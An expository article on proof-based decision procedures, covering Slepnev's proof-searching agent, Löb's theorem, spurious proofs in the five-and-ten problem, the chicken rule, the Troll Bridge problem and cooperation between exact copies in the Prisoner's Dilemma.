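# Proof-based decision procedures facing exact copies of themselves

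## Agents that decide by searching for proofs

Decision theory studies which action is best for an agent, given what the agent wants and believes. Textbooks usually place the agent outside the problem, where it picks from a menu of actions the one that leads to the best outcome. Proof-based decision procedures belong to a branch of decision theory that treats the agent as a computer program and the world as a larger program that contains it. The agent has the source code of both, and it chooses by searching for proofs of what the larger program returns if the agent takes one action or another.

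The idea was developed around 2010 on the blog Less Wrong and a related mailing list. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev gave the first explicit design in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), crediting earlier ideas of Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Much of the interest is in worlds that contain the agent's program more than once, for instance as the other player in a game, or inside a predictor that runs the program to find out what it will do.

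### The world program, the agent and the formal system

The world program, U, takes no input and returns a number, the payoff. U's code runs the agent program, A, perhaps several times, and A returns a number that stands for an action. Both programs are deterministic, so each returns the same value every time it runs. "A()=1" means that A returns 1, "U()=1000" means that U returns 1,000, and ⇒ means "if ... then".

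The agent also needs a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check whether a given text is a valid proof. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and induction. Peano arithmetic can also express statements about what programs return, because every program and every proof can be coded as a number using a method devised by Kurt Gödel.

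A reasons about U, which contains A, so A needs a description that includes its own source code. A can construct its source code by quining. It stores a template of its text with one gap, and an instruction to fill the gap with a quotation of the template. Filling the gap yields the program's complete text. A cannot store a full quotation of itself instead, because the quotation would have to be as long as the program containing it. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that, for any computable operation on source code, some program performs that operation on its own source code.

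Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969, is the standard test case. A small box holds $1,000. A large box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the large box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that it would take both. Let action 1 be taking the large box alone and action 2 taking both. If the predictor works by running the agent's program, the whole problem fits in a few lines:

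```
def U():
    small = 1000
    large = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0      # the prediction
    return large if A() == 1 else large + small   # the choice
```

### Why "if I did otherwise" is hard to define

To choose well here, the agent has to compare what it gets by taking one box with what it gets by taking both. But A is deterministic. If its code makes it return 1, then it is logically impossible for it to return 2, and U contains no alternative history to inspect. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the philosophical term "counterpossible" for a conditional about what would follow from something logically impossible.

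Ordinary logic uses the material conditional as a stand-in for "if... then". "P ⇒ Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if A in fact returns 1, then "A()=2 ⇒ U()=1000", "A()=2 ⇒ U()=0" and "A()=2 ⇒ U()=1000000000" are all true, and the truth of such conditionals is not enough to rank the actions.

An agent that acts on estimates of which statements are true can choose badly even when those estimates are accurate, as a commenter under Slepnev's post pointed out. Suppose action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and the agent's estimator assigns 99% probability to both "A()=1 ⇒ U()=1" and "A()=2 ⇒ U()=5". The agent takes action 2, because 5 is more than 1. Both statements are then true, the second because it describes what happened and the first because its antecedent is false. The agent gets 5 when it could have had 1,000.

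A false antecedent makes a conditional true, but S can use this to prove the conditional only if it can prove the antecedent false. If S cannot settle which action A takes, it cannot prove arbitrary payoffs this way, and a proof about the payoff has to use the code of U.

### Slepnev's agent

The agent of 2010 works as follows.

1. Fix a maximum length for proofs.
2. Go through every text up to that length and check whether it is a valid proof in S.
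3. Keep the proofs whose conclusion has the form A()=a ⇒ U()=u, for any action a and any payoff u.
4. Find the largest u among these conclusions and return the action a that goes with it.

If the search turns up nothing, the agent needs some default, and Slepnev suggested a random action or zero.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs only short proofs. If A()=1, the program U puts 1,000,000 in the large box and returns that amount. If A()=2, U leaves the large box empty and returns 1,000. Neither proof depends on the details of A's code. The agent finds proofs of "A()=1 ⇒ U()=1000000" and "A()=2 ⇒ U()=1000", and takes only the large box.

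The search always ends because only finitely many texts fit under the limit. It ends even when U contains the agent, since proving something about U does not require running it. If the agent instead worked out its payoff by running U, U would start A, which would start U again, without end. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^340 texts of length 200, far too many to search in practice, and Slepnev called the procedure completely impractical. Its purpose was to show that a deterministic program with full knowledge of its own code can still compare alternatives.

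The agent takes only one of the actions it compares, so its answer needs justifying. The winning statement is safe because the agent makes its antecedent true by returning a, so U really does return u if S proves only truths. The consistency of S prevents the trouble one would expect from the statements about the other actions. Suppose that S proved both "A()=2 ⇒ U()=1000" and "A()=2 ⇒ U()=2000". Since U returns a single value, S could then prove A()≠2, and from that it could prove "A()=2 ⇒ U()=u" for any u, including a billion. The agent would find the proof for a billion and return 2, provided the length limit leaves room for the extra lines. S would then have proved a falsehood about a finite computation that anyone can check step by step, which would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent, and hardly anyone expects it to be.

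This guarantee shows only that the agent receives the payoff it has proved for the action it takes. It does not show that the other action would have paid what its proof assigns to it, and the same commenter doubted that this second claim has a clear meaning beyond "the search found such a theorem". Agents that settle for the first proof they find about each action are at greater risk of choosing badly, because a spurious proof, which is valid but rests on the fact that the agent does not take the action, can lead them to take the worse action. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev complained that the length limit is a magic constant that nobody can derive from the world program, and he replaced it with an idealised oracle for provability.

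### Löb's theorem

We can see that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but the agent cannot prove this beforehand within its own search. If there were a proof of A()=1 well under the length limit, the agent could extend it to a proof of A()≠2, and then to a proof that action 2 pays a billion, so it would take action 2 instead. A much longer proof of A()=1 does exist, which traces the agent's entire run line by line, but it is far over the limit. Our own short argument assumes that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S cannot prove this unless S is inconsistent.

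Löb's theorem extends Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and explains most of the surprising behaviour of proof-based agents. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) states it for Peano arithmetic (S): for any statement P, if S proves "if P is provable in S, then P", then S proves P. S therefore proves this conditional only for statements that it also proves outright. When P is "0=1", the conditional is equivalent to the claim that S is consistent, so if S proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0=1, which is Gödel's theorem.

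In the proof, □P means "S proves P". The same trick that lets a program refer to itself gives a sentence L that S proves equivalent to "□L ⇒ P".

- Suppose that S proves L. Then S proves □L ⇒ P. It also proves □L, because S can verify any proof that exists. So S proves P.
- S can carry out the reasoning of the previous step, and so S proves □L ⇒ □P.
- By hypothesis S proves □P ⇒ P. Joining the two conditionals, S proves □L ⇒ P, which is equivalent to L.
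- So S proves L. It therefore proves □L as well, and from these two it proves P.

Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, gives a small example in *AI cooperation in practice*. A program obtains its own source code by quining, then searches all proofs in the formal system S up to some length for a proof that it returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then for 3, and if every search fails it returns 0. This program returns 1. Let P be "this program returns 1". S can prove from the code that if a proof of P exists, the program finds it and returns 1, so S proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, S proves P. The search then finds that proof, and the program returns 1. (Strictly, because the search has a length limit, the argument needs a version of the theorem for bounded proofs and a large enough limit.) The same argument does not work for 2, because the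 program tries 1 first, and S would have to prove that the first search fails.

### Nobody has to point out the copies

The Newcomb program above refers to A by name, so a cruder method would also work. The agent could replace every call to A with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and compare the results. A reader of Slepnev's post proposed this, and Slepnev admitted that his proof search adds little on such problems. Proof search has an advantage when the program contains a copy of A that is not named A.

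Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, rewrote the problem so that the predictor runs a second program, A2, which returns the same value as A but need not resemble it in any other way. Substituting actions only at the visible call to A now holds the prediction fixed, which wrongly makes taking both boxes look better by $1,000. A proof search avoids this error if S proves A2()=A(), because "A()=1 ⇒ U()=1000000" then follows as before, with one extra step.

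Nesov concluded from this that the problem statement should not specify how the payoff depends on the agent's choice; the agent has to work that out from the code. U has no parameters, and once the code of A replaces every call to A, nothing in U marks where the agent's choice enters the world. If a programmer marks one place as "the agent's action", the agent may overlook the others. Soares and Fallenstein make the same case against methods that represent the world as a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm. Whoever draws the graph must recognise that two machines run the same algorithm, even if one uses a different programming language or has been deliberately disguised. An agent that searches for proofs must instead establish this in the proof itself.

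This works for a copy only if S can prove the match within the length limit, and only if U depends on A solely through what A returns. A world program that reads the agent's source code or counts its steps could single out this design and penalise it, and Slepnev accepted that no agent does well in every such world.

### Three decision theories and one game

Proof-based agents grew out of a dispute about what to hold fixed when imagining a different action. Causal decision theory (CDT), the standard academic view, recommends the act with the best causal effects and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the calculation using a causal graph. The agent finds the node for its action, cuts the links from that node's causes, sets the node to the action in question, and works out the effects. In Newcomb's problem,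 the predictor has already filled the boxes, so under CDT taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking only the large box, whatever the large box holds. Agents who follow CDT therefore take both and leave with $1,000.

Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it runs. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction and the choice are outputs of the same computation, so they change together, and the agent takes one box.

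Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates whole policies, where a policy specifies an action for every observation the agent might make. It picks the policy that is best by the agent's starting beliefs, counting every place where the program runs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where using the starting beliefs matters. A blackmailer demands $100 million under threat of a $150 million loss, but only from agents that he predicts will pay. Paying looks cheaper once the threat has arrived, but a policy of refusing is better when judged beforehand because it prevents the threat. Dai left open how the agent works out the consequences of its own output, and Slepnev's proof search is one way to do this. When the agent observes nothing, a policy is a single action, and the proof search needs only statements of the form A()=a ⇒ U()=u.

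The other standard problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet if both defect, each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated. A world program U for this game runs both players' programs and returns the row player's payoff. If the column player is an exact copy of the row player, whose program is A, then U runs A twice.

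### What "exploited" can mean

Critics often call these agents exploitable, which can mean at least three things. In the everyday sense, an opponent profits at the agent's expense. For example, the agent cooperates and gets 0 while the opponent defects and gets 5.

"Spurious" can also refer to tampering with the agent's reasoning. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) considers an agent that accepts a proof as input, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier gives the agent a valid proof that worsens its choice, even though the agent checks the proof correctly.

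An agent may also earn less than a different agent would have earned in the same problem. An agent that follows CDT leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000, which is $999,000 less than an agent that takes one box gets, but no one else gains that money. Similarly, two players who defect against each other get 1 each instead of 3, and neither benefits from the other's loss. Such a comparison counts against an agent only if the problem is fair, which roughly means that payoffs depend on what agents choose or would choose and not on how they reach the choice. A problem that fines an agent by name is unfair, because any agent could be made to earn less than others that way.

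## A valid proof that leads the agent to the worse action

Slepnev's first design guarantees that the agent receives the payoff it has proved for the action it takes. The five-and-ten problem shows how little that can be worth. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about the money. Nobody predicts its choice, and there is no copy of it anywhere. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, give programs for the world and the agent that amount to this:

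```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == 10 else 5

def A():
    search for proofs, up to a large limit, of statements of the form
        "(A()=5 ⇒ U()=x) and (A()=10 ⇒ U()=y)"
    if one turns up with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

Here x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes $10 unless it finds a proof that favours $5. If the limit is high enough, it finds such a proof and takes $5, although one would expect none to exist.

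### How the agent talks itself into $5

Let P be the statement "if A()=5 then U()=5, and if A()=10 then U()=0".

1. Suppose that S proves P, with a proof under the limit.
2. The search then finds a proof with x=5 and y=0, so A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false antecedent and is true as well.
5. So P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of A and U, and S can carry it out. S therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
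6. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
7. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes $5.

(Because the search has a limit, the argument again needs the version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs.)

Every step of the argument is valid and P is true, although the argument looks circular. In this world, P is equivalent to "A()=5". If the agent takes $5, both halves of P hold. If it takes $10, U returns 10 and the second half fails. A proof of P therefore amounts to a proof that the agent takes $5, even though it is written as a comparison of two payoffs.

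S also proves "A()=10 ⇒ U()=10", which follows from the code of U. Together with the second half of P, this implies A()≠10, which is true, so there is no contradiction. S remains sound, meaning it proves only true statements. The mistake is in the agent's decision rule, which treats y as the amount the agent would have received. Searching longer does not help, because the proof remains valid.

Slepnev's agent of 2010 avoids this mistake because it acts on the largest payoff it finds, and from a short proof that it refuses $10, it could also prove that $10 pays a billion. The agent above acts on any proof that favours $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this biases the example towards $5, since a proof can trigger only that action. They also consider an agent that looks for any proofs about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and takes the better action. It takes $10, because the proofs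 that follow directly from the code of U are short. But if U reaches the same payoffs through a long computation, these proofs grow longer, while a spurious proof can bypass the computation and may come first.

A real agent can't be certain that its hardware will work, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this uncertainty solves the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still use the same argument within that 95%. Uncertainty can also produce well-defined but absurd estimates. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to end badly because it would be malfunctioning if it went there, a reason that has nothing to do with the path itself.

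### A supplier of malicious proofs

The five-and-ten agent does its own searching. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a separate program, Q, does the searching, and the agent only checks what Q supplies. Slepnev could not simply hand the agent a fixed proof about how it responds to that very proof, because the proof would have to contain itself. He therefore let the proof refer to the program that generates it:

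```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
        "A(Q())=a ⇒ U()=u, and A(Q())≠a ⇒ U()≤u":
        return a
    otherwise: decide in some other way
```

The agent accepts a recommendation only if it comes with a proof that no other action would yield higher utility. Let X be the statement "A(Q())=1 ⇒ U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 ⇒ U()≤5", which recommends the worse action. Q searches all proofs in order and returns the first proof of X it finds. X and Q refer to each other, which quining makes possible.

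If X is provable, Q finds a proof of it. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1, so U returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its antecedent is false. This reasoning can be carried out in S from the code, so S proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem S proves X. Q's search therefore succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, when any other action would have given it 10.

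Nesov attributed the harm to Q ignoring any natural proof that another action is better. Q accepts only the spurious argument, and the agent acts on whatever Q returns. The Löb step needs both features. An ordinary search stops at the first acceptable proof of any recommendation, so even if X is provable, the search may return a proof of something else first. In that case, "if X is provable, then X" cannot be inferred from the code.

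A designer could build such a searcher by accident, by telling it to start with actions that probably have short proofs. In Slepnev's example, U does a long calculation before it returns 10. The natural proof in favour of the better action has to work through that calculation, but the spurious proof for action 1 can skip it, so the searcher may find the spurious proof first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same searcher might choose correctly because of a spurious proof, and its success would not show whether it was safe.

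### The chicken rule

Nesov also proposed the standard repair. Before the agent looks for proofs about payoffs, it checks, for each action a, whether S proves A()≠a. If S does, the agent takes a immediately. This is called the "chicken rule" because it has been described as playing chicken with the universe. If S is sound, the agent never takes an action under this rule, because doing so would make a theorem of S false.

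The rule breaks the derivation at step 2. Suppose again that S proves P. Since S also proves "A()=10 ⇒ U()=10", it proves A()≠10. An agent with the rule responds by taking $10, so U returns 10 and P is false. P's provability therefore no longer implies P, and Löb's theorem does not apply. The check must search for proofs long enough to include the few extra lines from P to A()≠10. The same check would protect an agent from Q if the agent runs it before reading Q's proof.

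Slepnev's full agent uses an oracle for the check, but ordinary proof search can serve a similar purpose. In *a solution to spurious counterfactuals for functional*, the agent considers the actions one at a time. For each action a, it searches in order of length for proofs that a leads to some payoff and for proofs of A()≠a, and it returns a immediately if it finds one of the latter. Suppose the shortest proof that a leads to some payoff has length n. Then S has no proof of A()≠a of length n or less, since the agent would find it and make its conclusion false by taking a. This rules out spurious proofs that first show that the agent avoids a and then derive an arbitrary conclusion from the false antecedent. A spurious proof that reaches its conclusion by a shorter route would still be possible.

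The rule looks strange because it tells the agent to do the opposite of what it has proved it will do. Nesov defended it in the discussion of *Decision Theory* (2018), by abramdemski and Garrabrant. An agent that finds a proof about its own action does not yet know whether its situation is real or an impossible hypothetical. If the agent would defy such a proof, the situation in which it finds one cannot arise.

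Garrabrant showed in the same discussion that a seemingly milder fix, ignoring proofs about one's own action, can fail when the world contains an exact copy of the agent. Two agents with the same source code each face the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Each agent ignores theorems about its own choice but can still accept the theorem that its twin takes $5, which makes $10 appear to pay nothing. It can also prove that the two choices always match, which makes $10 look better. If the agents default to $5 when their proofs conflict, both take $5, and the proof about the twin follows from Löb's theorem.

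Garrabrant also warned that the chicken rule was designed for deductively closed systems, in which anything that follows from the theorems is also a theorem. A theorem prover without this property might fail to prove "I take 5" and yet prove "I take 5 and 1+1=2". The rule would not fire, but the agent could still use the second statement to complete the loop.

### Agents that know their own search order

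In the derivation above, the only action a proof could lead the agent to take was taking $5. The argument needs further assumptions if the agent searches separately for the payoff of each action. Benson-Tilsen marks two steps that go from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find that proof". For example, the agent has to know that it would find a proof that taking $10 pays 0 before any proof that taking $10 pays something else. Without this condition, a parallel argument would prove that the agent takes $10, and S would be inconsistent.

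Benson-Tilsen therefore asks how an agent behaves when it knows its search order exactly. The agent has a provability oracle, which correctly determines whether S proves a given statement. For each action, the agent uses the oracle to check a fixed list of possible payoffs in order and records the first one that S proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. In this world, the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, and for every action S can prove that action's true payoff.

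Call the payoff at the top of an action's list its first guess. The agent always records either the true payoff or the first guess. S proves the true payoff, so the agent can record something else only if S also proves a wrong one. As with Slepnev's agent, two conflicting payoffs for an action let S prove every payoff for it, including the first guess. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on just two numbers per action, and it can be predicted by comparing actions in pairs (leaving ties aside):

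- Action b beats action a if b's true payoff and b's first guess are both higher than a's first guess.
- If neither action beats the other in this way, the one with the higher true payoff wins.

The agent compares the actions in a single pass, keeping the winner each time, and takes the one left at the end. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem the first guess is 5 for $5 and 0 for $10. Since 5 is higher than 0, the agent takes $5. Löb's theorem explains this choice, because if S proves that the agent does not take $10, the agent records 0 for $10 and 5 for $5, and so does not take $10. If the first guess is instead 0 for $5 and 5 for $10, the agent takes $10.

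If the designer knows the possible payoffs but not which action leads to which, the only search order that guarantees the best action starts every action's list with a payoff at least as high as any possible one, such as a formal symbol for infinity. If some list starts lower, the agent may choose another action that pays more than the lowest first guess, even if the action with that guess would have paid far more. Starting with infinity has the same effect as the chicken rule. If S proved that the agent avoids some action, the agent would record infinity for that action. It would then have to take an action whose recorded payoff is infinite and therefore false. This cannot happen if S is sound, so every recorded payoff is true.

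Benson-Tilsen sums this up by saying that the rule is the only way to win, but the theorem compares only search orders for this one kind of agent. Other orders can work in a particular world, as the last example shows. The paper treats the result as only slight evidence that agents with perfect logical knowledge must limit their self-knowledge. It also leaves open whether an agent with the rule would delete it from its own code if it could.

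### A bridge that punishes the rule

The main objection to the chicken rule comes from a problem that Sam Eisenstat devised and Abram Demski presented in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. It gets 0 for staying and 10 for crossing safely. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and S is inconsistent. S is presumably consistent, so any agent that crossed would get 10.

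The agent in this version takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays put unless it can prove that crossing is better. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The following argument is within S.

1. Suppose that S proves C, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if S proves that crossing leads to some better payoff. Together with C, this means that S proves that the agent does not cross.
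3. The agent crosses because of a proof that S can verify, so S also proves that the agent crosses.
4. S is then inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if C is provable, C is true, and by Löb's theorem S proves C.

The agent does not cross the bridge. Demski objects to its reason, which is its certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the choice itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that S is consistent and so cannot prove the bridge safe.

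In the probabilistic version, the agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Calculating that expectation for an action with probability zero means dividing by zero, so the agent also follows a form of the chicken rule: if it assigns probability zero to an action, it takes that action. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of this rule. Let C be the statement that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up. Suppose C is provable and the agent crosses. Crossing then has an expected value of −10, so the agent must be crossing because of the rule, and the bridge blows up. This shows that if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is therefore provable, and the agent does not cross.

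The size of the loss makes no difference. If the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, the agent would still turn down a gain of 10, no matter how unlikely it thought an inconsistency was. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the proof, that one agent that learns from experience could cross safely many times, then find the argument one day and stop crossing.

Some readers thought that the agent reasons well. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski came close to accepting this for the agent that needs proof, but not for the probabilistic agent, which could treat crossing as a calculated risk. He compared the probabilistic agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four moves but rejects it, reasoning that only bad players put their queen in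 danger and that a bad player would bungle the mate.

Defenders of proof-based agents have also called the problem unfair. This objection has some merit for the probabilistic version, where the troll looks at which clause of the program led the agent to cross. It has less merit for the logical version, where the payoff depends on whether the agent crosses and on a fact of arithmetic, and a program that simply crosses gets 10.

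Dropping the chicken rule would bring back spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes the choice as a dilemma, because an agent is vulnerable to spurious proofs if it obeys a proof about its own action and to the troll if it is ready to defy one.

Demski's own solution, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, drops the assumption that an agent should evaluate an action by adding "I take this action" to what it knows and seeing what follows. Instead, the agent holds separate expectations about what each action would bring. These must agree with its ordinary conditional expectations in real situations but may differ from them within a hypothetical. An agent that expects 10 from crossing still expects 10 in the hypothetical where C is provable, so it crosses for a good reason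 and the bridge holds. C is then false in that hypothetical, and the Löb argument fails.

The drawback is that the agent would, in some hypothetical, act against something it had proved. One reader found this alarming. Demski answered that any solution seems to need something like this, and that such an agent would never actually encounter the proof. He had not constructed a theory that makes the two sets of expectations agree where they should. He thought this agreement was necessary because an agent whose two sets of expectations differ in practice will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

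The more recent *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents preserve their own properties over time. It notes that earlier work on agents that must prove their actions acceptable ran into serious obstacles from Löb's theorem, and it sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. Using probabilities is not enough to get an agent across the bridge, though, because the second troll was designed for an agent that already uses them.

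## The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy

When a proof-based agent with the chicken rule plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, both players cooperate, as its designers hoped. Each cares only about its own payoff, and neither needs to be told that the other is a copy. The simplest proof concerns an agent that Slepnev and Nesov worked out in 2011 and that Slepnev presented in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

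### Three steps and an oracle

The agent has the source code of U and of itself, and it runs as follows:

```
def A():
    for each action a:                       # step 1
        if S proves "A()≠a": return a
    for each action a:                       # step 2
        find a payoff u such that S proves "A()=a ⇒ U()=u"
        if there is none: halt with an error
    return the action with the highest u     # step 3
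```

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which keeps the agent from relying on proofs that it won't take some action. Steps 2 and 3 compare payoffs as in Slepnev's first design, except that the agent now needs a payoff for every action before it chooses.

To find out whether S proves a statement, the agent uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a given program ever stops. The agent gives the oracle a program that goes through the proofs in S one by one and stops if it finds a proof of the statement. If that program stops, S proves the statement.

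One reader objected that a halting oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, whereas A and U both call the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only whether a proof search halts. The search is an ordinary program, and A and U appear only in the statement it tries to prove. S does need an axiom about the oracle to prove anything about programs that call it, but a very weak one is enough, namely that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

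### Two lemmas for Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's proof that the agent takes only the large box rests on two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A()=1 ⇒ U()=1000000" and "A()=2 ⇒ U()=1000".

Slepnev's first agent proved these same two statements, and they follow from the code of U, whatever the rest of A contains.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, S proves no other payoff for either action.

Suppose S also proved "A()=1 ⇒ U()=42". Since U returns only one value, S would then have a proof of A()≠1 from this theorem and Lemma 1. The agent would then return 1 in step 1, unless it had already returned 2 because S also proved A()≠2. In both cases the agent takes an action that S has proved it does not take, so S has proved a falsehood. The same argument applies to action 2.

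If S is sound, step 1 never produces an action, step 2 finds exactly one payoff for each action, and step 3 compares 1,000,000 with 1,000.

### The same program in both seats

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, U runs A twice and looks up the row player's payoff:

```
def U():
    me = A()
    other = A()
    if me == C and other == C: return 3
    if me == C and other == D: return 0
    if me == D and other == C: return 5
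    return 1
```

Both lemmas also hold here. S proves that "me" and "other" are equal, because they come from the same program with the same input. The lines that return 0 and 5 can therefore never run, so S proves "A()=C ⇒ U()=3" and "A()=D ⇒ U()=1". If S proved any other payoff for cooperating, it would also prove A()≠C, which the chicken rule would make false. The same holds for defecting. The agent compares 3 with 1 and cooperates, and so does its copy.

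The agent still defects against a column player that always makes the same move. If the column player always defects, S proves that cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1, so the agent defects. If the column player always cooperates, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5, so the agent defects again.

Two simpler designs that readers proposed under Slepnev's post show how easily an agent can miss that its copy will act as it does. One again replaces each call to A with a fixed action. Suppose the copy appears in U under another name, A', and reasons about its opponent. A' then faces a program that always cooperates or one that always defects, and it defects against both. The agent therefore concludes that it would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects.

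The other proposal replaced the chicken rule with the assumption that each player has a tiny chance of malfunctioning and acting at random. Every action is then possible, so the agent can calculate what to expect from each. But if the two players malfunction independently, defecting looks better whatever their program does. If the program defects, a player that cooperates must be malfunctioning, while its opponent almost certainly is not, so cooperating yields about 0 and defecting about 1. If the program cooperates, a player that defects by accident gets about 5 instead of 3. Slepnev replied that the method needs the copies to malfunction together, which is unrealistic in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

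### What the oracle buys

The 2010 agent needed an arbitrary limit on the length of proofs, because an agent that searches without a limit and stops at the first proof that meets its criteria may stop at a spurious one. The oracle reports whether any proof exists, so the length and order of proofs no longer matter.

The oracle also gives "optimal" an exact meaning. An action is optimal relative to S if S proves a payoff for every action and this action's payoff is the highest. The agent returns such an action whenever one exists.

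All of this depends on S being unable to prove what the agent does. The agent first checks whether S proves A()≠C. S does not prove this statement, but it cannot prove that it doesn't. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that S fails to prove some statement would also prove that S is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. S therefore cannot prove which step the agent takes after this check. If the agent searches only proofs up to a fixed length, a long enough proof in S can trace its whole run.

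Some readers found this puzzling because the two lemmas appear to prove that the agent cooperates. They do prove it, but only by assuming that S is sound, so the proof requires a system stronger than S. If S is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms of set theory are enough. The agent would work equally well if S were set theory, but then we would have to assume that set theory is sound.

The theorem "A()=D ⇒ U()=1" has some content even though the agent never defects, because S does not prove A()≠D. We can therefore add "A()=D" to S as an axiom without creating a contradiction, and the enlarged system proves U()=1. *Third-person counterfactuals*, which studies how to judge actions that an agent did not take, treats the structures that satisfy Peano arithmetic as "impossible possible worlds". In every such world where the agent defects, its copy defects too. The comparison between cooperating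 and defecting is still relative to S, and S can be a poor guide. For example, the agent that refuses to cross the Troll Bridge is also doing what is optimal relative to S.

### Players who know which seat they are in

In Slepnev's version the two calls to A are indistinguishable, so S can match them in one line. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) proves a similar result for players with slightly different inputs. Nisan's agents are formulas of Peano arithmetic rather than programs, so they need no oracle. Each takes a description of the world and a number, 0 or 1, that indicates which player it is. The world gives each player 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Otherwise it gives the defector 2 and the cooperator −1.

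An agent of this kind first applies a chicken rule, taking one action if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will take the other. Otherwise it cooperates if, for some numbers a and b with a greater than b, Peano arithmetic proves that cooperating yields a and defecting yields b. In all remaining cases it defects.

The proof that both players cooperate is longer, because it has to establish that they match.

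1. Leave the chicken rule aside for now, and suppose that player 0 cooperates. Then there is a proof that cooperating pays it a and defecting pays it b, with a greater than b. Cooperating can pay only 1 or −1, and defecting only 2 or 0. (A proof of any other value would amount to a proof that player 0 avoids the action, and the chicken rule would apply.) The only possibility is that a is 1 and b is 0.
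2. Cooperating pays 1 only if player 1 also cooperates, and defecting pays 0 only if player 1 also defects. So Peano arithmetic proves that the two players match.
3. From this it also proves that player 1 gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so player 1 cooperates. By the same reasoning, if player 1 cooperates, so does player 0. The players therefore match whenever the chicken rule does not apply.
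4. Nisan shows separately that if the chicken rule applies to one player, it applies to the other with the same result. The players match in every case.
5. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 4, so it does prove that the players match. It follows that cooperating provably pays 1 and defecting provably pays 0, and both players cooperate.

The last step assumes that Peano arithmetic remains consistent when we add the axiom that it is consistent, which is a weaker assumption than soundness.

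Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev objected that a properly defined agent should not need the theorem, and guessed that Nisan had made the definition asymmetric by accident. The definition does treat the actions differently, because the agent defects whenever it cannot prove that cooperating is better. Nisan therefore checked the same game with the labels swapped, so that the players do well if both choose D. Both then choose D, which shows that their choice depends on the payoffs and not the labels.

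Nisan left open what happens when the payoffs are not symmetric. The proof above covers some of these cases because it uses only the order of each player's four payoffs. For example, doubling one player's payoffs doesn't change the result. The problem becomes difficult when the players disagree about which of the matching outcomes is better.

### Why modal UDT needs no chicken rule

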